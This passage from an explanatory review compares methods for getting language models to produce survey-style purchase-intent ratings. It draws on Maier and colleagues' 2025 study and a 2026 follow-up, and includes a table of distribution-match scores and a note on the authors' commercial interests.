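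Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, tested the method on 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had said how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played consumers with the same age, income and other characteristics. This task differs from rating a text, but both models again favoured one number when asked directly for a rating. They mostly chose 3 on a five-point scale, while people mostly chose 4 or 5.

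The table shows how closely the distributions match, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the correlation between the products' average scores and the human averages, as a share of the highest correlation that the noise in the human data allows.

| Method | GPT-4o: match | Gemini: match | GPT-4o: share of attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number requested directly | 0.26 | 0.39 | 80% |
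| Written answer, converted by the same model | 0.72 | 0.59 | 85% |
| Written answer, converted by similarity | 0.88 | 0.80 | 90% |

Maier and colleagues found that the distributions also improved when the same model converted the written answers to ratings, but they stayed narrow unless its prompt included examples of which statements deserve which rating. The further improvement from using similarity to reference statements is harder to interpret, because the researchers adjusted those statements by hand for the same 57 surveys. For a second question, about how relevant a product was, they wrote new statements. Similarity still gave Gemini the better distribution (0.81 against 0.62), but having the model convert the answers gave the better correlation (91 percent of the attainable level against 82).

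A model can also produce the right overall mix of 4s and 5s without distinguishing well between products. When Maier and colleagues removed the consumers' characteristics from Gemini's prompt, the match with the human distributions rose to 0.91, but Gemini distinguished the products much less well, and the correlation fell to 50 percent of the attainable level.

The authors work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, and PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy. Both companies have a commercial interest in a cheaper substitute for consumer surveys.

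A later paper, *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), reports less favorable results. The similarity method assigned the expected score to 65 to 77 percent of 69 test answers, depending on the embedding model, while Claude and GPT-4o reached 87 and 83 percent when converting the same kind of answers directly. Writing the reference statements in natural instead of formal language changed the similarity method's accuracy by 29 percentage points, so the method is sensitive to the wording of these statements instead of the rating prompt.

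The same study found that scores based on similarity had about four times the variance of scores from language models, and concluded that the models' scores were artificially precise. But greater variance isn't an improvement in itself, because the random errors of a less accurate method also spread scores out.
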